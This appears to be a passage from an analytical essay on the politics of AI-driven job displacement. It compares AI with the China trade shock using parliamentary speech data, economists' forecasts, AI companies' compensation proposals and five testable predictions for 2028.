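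Sledge's figure is more revealing than the losses. He infers from the networks' retreat from contested races that they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. They may also have decided that money has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote.

### What parliaments want to do about AI and work

Elsewhere, the best evidence comes from parliamentary speeches. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched in many languages for terms related to AI and automation and found 19,411 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of a sample of 538 speeches, and on 85.8% of a smaller set chosen to be difficult.

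The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker wanted. The shares below are of all responses mentioned in speeches about AI and work.

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workplace safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes |
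| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

Chueri and Törnberg conclude that parties are arguing about whether to speed up AI or restrain it, not about who should pay the losers. But their definition of compensation is narrow, because retraining people who lose their jobs also compensates them. If every mention of employee reskilling counted as compensation, its share would rise to about 12%.

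Much of the regulation that politicians propose would not protect ordinary jobs either. The largest share, 36.1%, concerns copyright, creative work and the media. Safeguards against job losses make up 27.2% of the proposed regulation, or about 6% of all responses.

Parties differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but a lot in what they said about it.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
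|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% mention a threat, under a third an opportunity | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and radical right | 80–86% mention an opportunity, about a third a threat | Enablement and investment |

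The radical right's position is surprising because people in Western Europe who were exposed to automation were more likely to support these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits the parties' usual talk of national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, while rules to protect workers do not. Voters who want limits on AI but would never vote for the radical left may therefore have few parties to choose from.

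Governing parties were somewhat more favourable to AI than opposition parties. Politicians in Spain, Italy, Belgium and Chile tended to stress the threat to work, while those in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States stressed the opportunity. In Germany, the radical-left party Die Linke has called for public rules to protect workers from AI, but it is in a minority.

Speeches linking AI to work made up only about 0.2% of all parliamentary speeches in 2023 and about 0.6% in early 2026. The study also covers little of the debate about data centres, because it left out AI speeches unrelated to work, and it ended six months before the American midterms. It measured speeches rather than laws, and parties may talk more about compensation once many people have lost their jobs.

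### Small gains and small losses so far

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is modest because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $700 million on equipment made abroad, only $300 million adds directly to American output. Furman puts the gain at about 0.6% when he includes the stock market boom that came with the construction. He calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

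A gain of 0.3% is not really comparable to the 0.2% that the best-known models estimate for the China shock, though the figures are close. Cheaper imports let American households buy more. Building data centres raises output while construction lasts, but it will make the country richer in the long run only if the finished centres produce something valuable enough.

Job losses also looked limited in studies from 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours,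 and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

The two results are compatible, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours. AI has become far more capable since these studies collected their data, so its effects may now be larger.

Opposition to AI seems to have arrived before either large gains or large losses. During the China shock, most of the growth in imports came before the swing to Republicans in House elections. Data centres, by contrast, went from being a minor issue to one that led to a series of landslide defeats in about a year.

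Fernandez and Rodrik's theory predicts early opposition when people don't know whether they will gain. But the local votes are weak evidence for that theory, because many of these voters were not uncertain. They expected to pay more for electricity and get little in return.

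## What do earlier shocks predict for AI-driven growth?

Few Americans had lost their jobs to AI by the time they voted on data centres, so those votes are a poor guide to how people would react to losing work. Comparisons with earlier shocks give mixed evidence. The workers most exposed to AI are better placed to recover than factory workers were, and less concentrated in particular towns. But employers openly name AI when they announce layoffs, most people can't point to anything it has made cheaper, and nobody knows when the change will level off.

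### Better-paid workers, spread more evenly

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues that AI is less threatening than Chinese imports were. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* looks at the 5% of American workers whose industries faced the largest growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. It compares them with people in occupations where AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of the tasks.

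| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| No education beyond high school | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

A worker who finishes half her tasks faster may do more of them, so the 27% is not a forecast of job losses. If the risk is limited to people with at least 90% of their tasks exposed, the share at risk falls below 1%.

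Well-paid workers coped better with Chinese competition than low-paid workers did. Over 16 years, low-paid manufacturing workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of their initial pay relative to similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. EIG expects educated workers displaced by AI to adapt much as the well-paid manufacturing workers did.

Workers displaced by AI may find it harder to change industries than workers displaced by Chinese imports did. An engineer at a failing furniture factory could move to an industry that China hadn't touched, but a paralegal whose law firm replaces her with AI may find that banks and insurers have stopped hiring for similar work too.

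The evidence on location is stronger. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the average exposure, compared with only 1.2 times for AI. David Autor makes a similar point in an interview with Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*. He says the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without much public reaction because "there is no clerical capital of America". He also expects AI to change what people do within industries, whereas Chinese competition eliminated whole industries at once.

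The distribution is less even by other measures. Five states account for about half of all American use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but only 38% of the working-age population. In *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, Angelo (2026) reports one professor's view that damage from AI could reach urban coffee shops, which depend on office workers' spending.

If the losses are spread evenly, governments can respond more easily. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates when the whole country loses jobs, but not just for a few factory towns. An even spread would also put affected workers in every swing state.

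AI's more even exposure across commuting zones would also make a backlash harder for researchers to measure. Suppose a shock changes the votes of 5% of people in an average zone, and the effect rises in proportion to exposure. The ten most exposed zones would differ from the average by 24 percentage points if exposure were as uneven as it was for Chinese imports, but by only one point with AI's exposure, even though the national effect might be just as large.

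### New jobs and higher prices

The surge in Chinese imports lasted more than a decade. A company could install AI software much faster than that, as EIG concedes, though replacing millions of workers would require data centres that take years to build.

A German county that lost factory jobs to imports might gain others from exports. AI has also created some jobs. Investment in AI helped American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, and construction added 8,000, while the country lost 6,000 overall (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But few paralegals displaced by AI will become electricians. Most of the new jobs in former factory towns went to people other than the workers who had lost theirs, and there is no obvious reason to expect displaced workers to do better this time.

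One of the main disputes that *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes is whether AI will create enough jobs. Optimists expect higher productivity to make people richer and increase their demand for work that only humans can do. Pessimists point to cases like the self-checkout. If four kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers, output per worker rises, but three jobs disappear unless the shop or its customers spend the savings on something that needs more workers.

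Cheaper goods could win AI some support, since people in survey experiments cared about prices at least as much as jobs. So far, the most visible price changes have been increases. EIG notes that prices for computers and similar equipment are rising at the fastest rate since 1959, and many voters blame data centres for their electricity bills. In the year to November, hourly wages rose by 3% and consumer prices by about 3.7%. AI is only one of many influences on inflation, but while real wages are falling, it will be hard to persuade people that AI is making life cheaper.

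### Companies that name AI as the reason

Robots often replaced workers gradually, and few companies announced it. Employers now say publicly that they are cutting jobs because of AI. In November they announced 75,321 job cuts and attributed 28% of them to AI (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). These employers included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

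That is about 21,000 jobs. American workers lose roughly 2.5 million jobs a month to layoffs and closures, so cuts attributed to AI are still less than 1% of the total. Some of these cuts may have other causes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggests that a technology company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also finds little support in labour data for employers' explanations.

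A false explanation for job losses can still affect politics. Some voters blamed trade for jobs lost to automation, and they may now blame AI for jobs lost to high interest rates or weak sales. AI executives have encouraged such blame by predicting large losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

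AI has one political advantage over imports, because many of the leading companies are American. In Chaudoin and Mangini's experiment, people were slightly less keen to limit automation when the technology was American-made. But the leading AI companies are few and very rich, which makes them easier to attack than thousands of firms that each bought a few robots.

### Where the comparison breaks down

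Lawyers, journalists and bankers often have access to newspaper editors and senators, which textile workers rarely had. GZERO Media imagines an Occupy Wall Street movement against AI led by Wall Street. Influential professions could also protect their members without a mass movement. A medical association, for example, could quietly persuade a legislature to require a doctor's signature on every diagnosis.

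The bigger difference is that AI may keep improving. The surge in Chinese imports ended around 2010, and a machinist who retrained as a nurse in 2003 no longer had to compete with them, but a copywriter who retrains as a bookkeeper in 2027 may have to retrain again in 2029 if AI can do bookkeeping by then.

Opposition to AI is less likely to fade if AI keeps displacing workers year after year. Fernandez and Rodrik expected opposition to fade after a change because people who had feared losing would discover that they had gained, but people can discover this only once the change ends. Suppose AI displaces a tenth of the remaining workers in an occupation every year. Nine in ten keep their jobs in any one year, but only 35% keep them for ten years, so a majority could feel safe this year and still have good reason to want AI stopped.

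### Will higher unemployment start the backlash?

Andrew Hall, a political scientist who studied import competition and trade votes in Congress with James Feigenbaum, argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet started a backlash. He defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026), he notes that at most 1% of people in a Fox News poll named AI as the country's most important issue. State bills on AI and work were modest, mostly limiting how employers monitor workers or use software to hire and fire them.

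Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. Recent research suggests that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise could have reversed the 2024 result. Hall calls the threshold arbitrary and says he is speculating. The research comes mostly from recessions, when output and employment fall together, whereas an AI boom would raise output while lowering employment.

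Unemployment was 4.3% in March, so Hall's threshold would be about 6.3%. By November the rate had fallen to 4.0%, yet voters had blocked data centres and two members of Congress had introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. Hall would probably discount the local votes, since he thinks opposition to data centres may have more to do with the buildings than with AI. The bill is harder to dismiss as mild, but it failed, and one bill is little evidence of a mass movement.

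His threshold has two weaknesses. Unemployment was falling when import competition helped elect Donald Trump in 2016, so backlash doesn't require a high national rate. The rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. If 626 of 1,000 adults are in the labour force and 25 of them are unemployed, the rate is 4.0%. If 35 of the workers then lose their jobs and stop looking, the labour force shrinks to 591 and unemployment rises only to 4.2%. Something similar happened on a small scale in November, when the rate fell because 178,000 people had left the workforce.

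Economists expect AI to have a similar effect if it improves very quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists' median forecast was annual growth of 2.5%, with unemployment around 5%. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks.

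In that scenario, the median economist expects growth of about 3.5% a year, which would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the main forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The economists attribute about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth. Unemployment would reach only 6%, just short of Hall's threshold.

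These forecasts are very uncertain. The economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario runs from 45.5% to 61%. They made their predictions before most of AI's progress in 2026, and might now give the rapid scenario a higher chance.

### Small layoffs and party politics

Other writers think a backlash could start with far fewer job losses. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election and argues that even temporary job losses will cause a backlash, because talk of higher productivity won't satisfy people who have lost their livelihoods. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says AI is following "the same playbook" as the China shock, according to Fortune (2026).

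Hall cites research that would explain how a few layoffs could move many votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg found that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. An accountant whose former classmates can't find work may vote differently even if her own job is safe. But AI still came last among the issues that drove votes in the 2026 midterms, after a year in which employers blamed it for many layoffs, so visible layoffs on that scale haven't been enough to move many votes.

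Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects Democrats and Republicans to divide over jobs. In *AI & Jobs*, an essay from around mid-2025, he argues that Democrats have more to gain from opposing AI. Many of the exposed workers are young, urban and Democratic, and the party's populists already campaign against large companies. Republicans have tied themselves to AI executives and donors, and a party in government can't easily run against a boom it has promoted. He thinks Republicans will instead celebrate the construction and factory jobs that AI creates.

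The midterms only partly support Leicht's prediction, because many Republicans also opposed data centres. But his prediction was about jobs, and the parties have not yet fought an election over jobs lost to AI.

### What AI companies have offered

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to share the gains. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour week, benefits that would rise automatically in a crisis, and a public wealth fund paid for partly by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offered ideas for further study, which Hall says included wealth funds and adjustment assistance modelled on the American programme for workers hurt by trade.

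A wealth fund would have to be enormous to replace anyone's wages. A fund that held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year would give each of about 270 million American adults roughly $150 annually. Autor sees shared ownership more as a hedge against skills losing value, since most people own little else. He thinks it would also preserve people's political voice, because people have a say in a democracy when others regard them as contributors.

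A shorter working week could spread the remaining work and let more people keep the standing that comes with a job. But cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay makes each hour of work 25% more expensive. Unless workers produce 25% more per hour, employers would have another reason to replace them.

Adjustment assistance has the worst record. The programme for workers displaced by trade failed to reach most of the people it was meant to help. Proving that someone lost a job to AI would be at least as hard as proving that they lost it to imports, because people have so little trust in companies' own explanations for layoffs.

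In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) avoids that problem by tying most help to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would expand investment accounts for individuals and insure workers against moving to lower-paid jobs. At about 10%, it would also extend unemployment benefits and introduce rules to slow how quickly companies replace workers. If unemployment passed its historical peak, Anthropic would consider a basic income and new taxes, including on AI companies.

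Setting the amounts and triggers in advance would give workers more reason to believe the promise, though Congress could still repeal it. But if Hall is right, voters would revolt at a little over 6% unemployment, well before the longer benefits began. The investment accounts would start small. A $5,000 account growing by 7% a year would hold about $9,800 after ten years, roughly two months' pay for someone earning $60,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

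### Can the companies write the bargain?

Hall thinks such plans will fail whatever their details. He argues that Americans got the New Deal after strikes and pressure from populists such as Huey Long, and that people are unlikely to accept a settlement designed by the companies that caused the disruption. He compares such a settlement to an offer one side makes before negotiations begin. He also expects people who lose their jobs to demand much more, such as bans on AI in particular industries or the break-up of AI companies.

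Some critics also doubt the companies' motives. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats OpenAI's paper as self-promotion by a company preparing to sell shares.

The companies reply that they are only offering ideas. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites people to choose among its proposals "through the democratic process", and the company later gave $1 million, plus credits for using its models, to 14 outside projects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $350 million for research and fellowships and says workers should help shape its plans. Neither company has given workers a vote on anything. But Brookings notes that some elected officials and scholars support similar ideas, and a law passed by Congress would not be illegitimate just because a company suggested it.

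The best reply to Hall is that waiting until the losers have organised could mean waiting until they have nothing to bargain with. American workers had some bargaining power before their government signed trade agreements, but very little afterwards. If AI makes workers easier to replace, a strike will be a weaker threat in five years than it is today. Spain's coal agreement suggests a way to meet both Hall's concern and this one, since the unions negotiated it before the mines closed.

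Hall doesn't want to wait for a crisis either. He wants the companies to publish better data on how AI affects jobs, and he supports laws that would make them share profits only if unemployment reached a set level. Anthropic published a quite similar plan a month later, and its main disagreement with Hall is over who should write such a plan.

### Five predictions that could fail

Earlier shocks support some predictions about AI, with varying confidence. Each prediction could prove wrong by the end of 2028 or soon after.

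1. At least 5% of American voters will name AI as the issue that drove their vote in 2028, even if unemployment stays below 6.3%. The figure was 1% in Cygnal's poll after the 2026 midterms. If unemployment stays low and a similar poll finds less than 5%, Hall's view that a backlash needs much higher unemployment will look stronger.

2. Places more exposed to AI will not shift very differently from other places. Between the 2024 and 2028 presidential elections, the change in the vote should differ by less than one percentage point between commuting zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. Researchers can test this with county election results and data on occupations from before 2024, but they will have to allow for education, because educated places may be changing their votes for other reasons.

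3. Democrats will sponsor most of the state bills that restrict employers from replacing workers with AI. Legislative records for 2027 and 2028 will show whether they do. If Republicans sponsor at least as many, Leicht is wrong about which party gains from the issue.

4. Politicians will keep talking much more about speeding up or restricting AI than about paying the people who lose from it. Compensation made up 2.3% of the responses that Chueri and Törnberg found in parliamentary speeches about AI and work. If it passes 10% when someone repeats their count with the same definitions in 2028, the prediction fails.

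5. People who keep their jobs in occupations that AI is shrinking will move towards the radical right more than people who lose theirs. Kurer found this pattern among routine workers in Europe, and the long-running household surveys he used could test it again. This is the least certain of the five, because Kurer's workers had mostly modest qualifications and many of those exposed to AI have degrees. If the people who lose their jobs move further, lost income will look more important than the fear of losing status.
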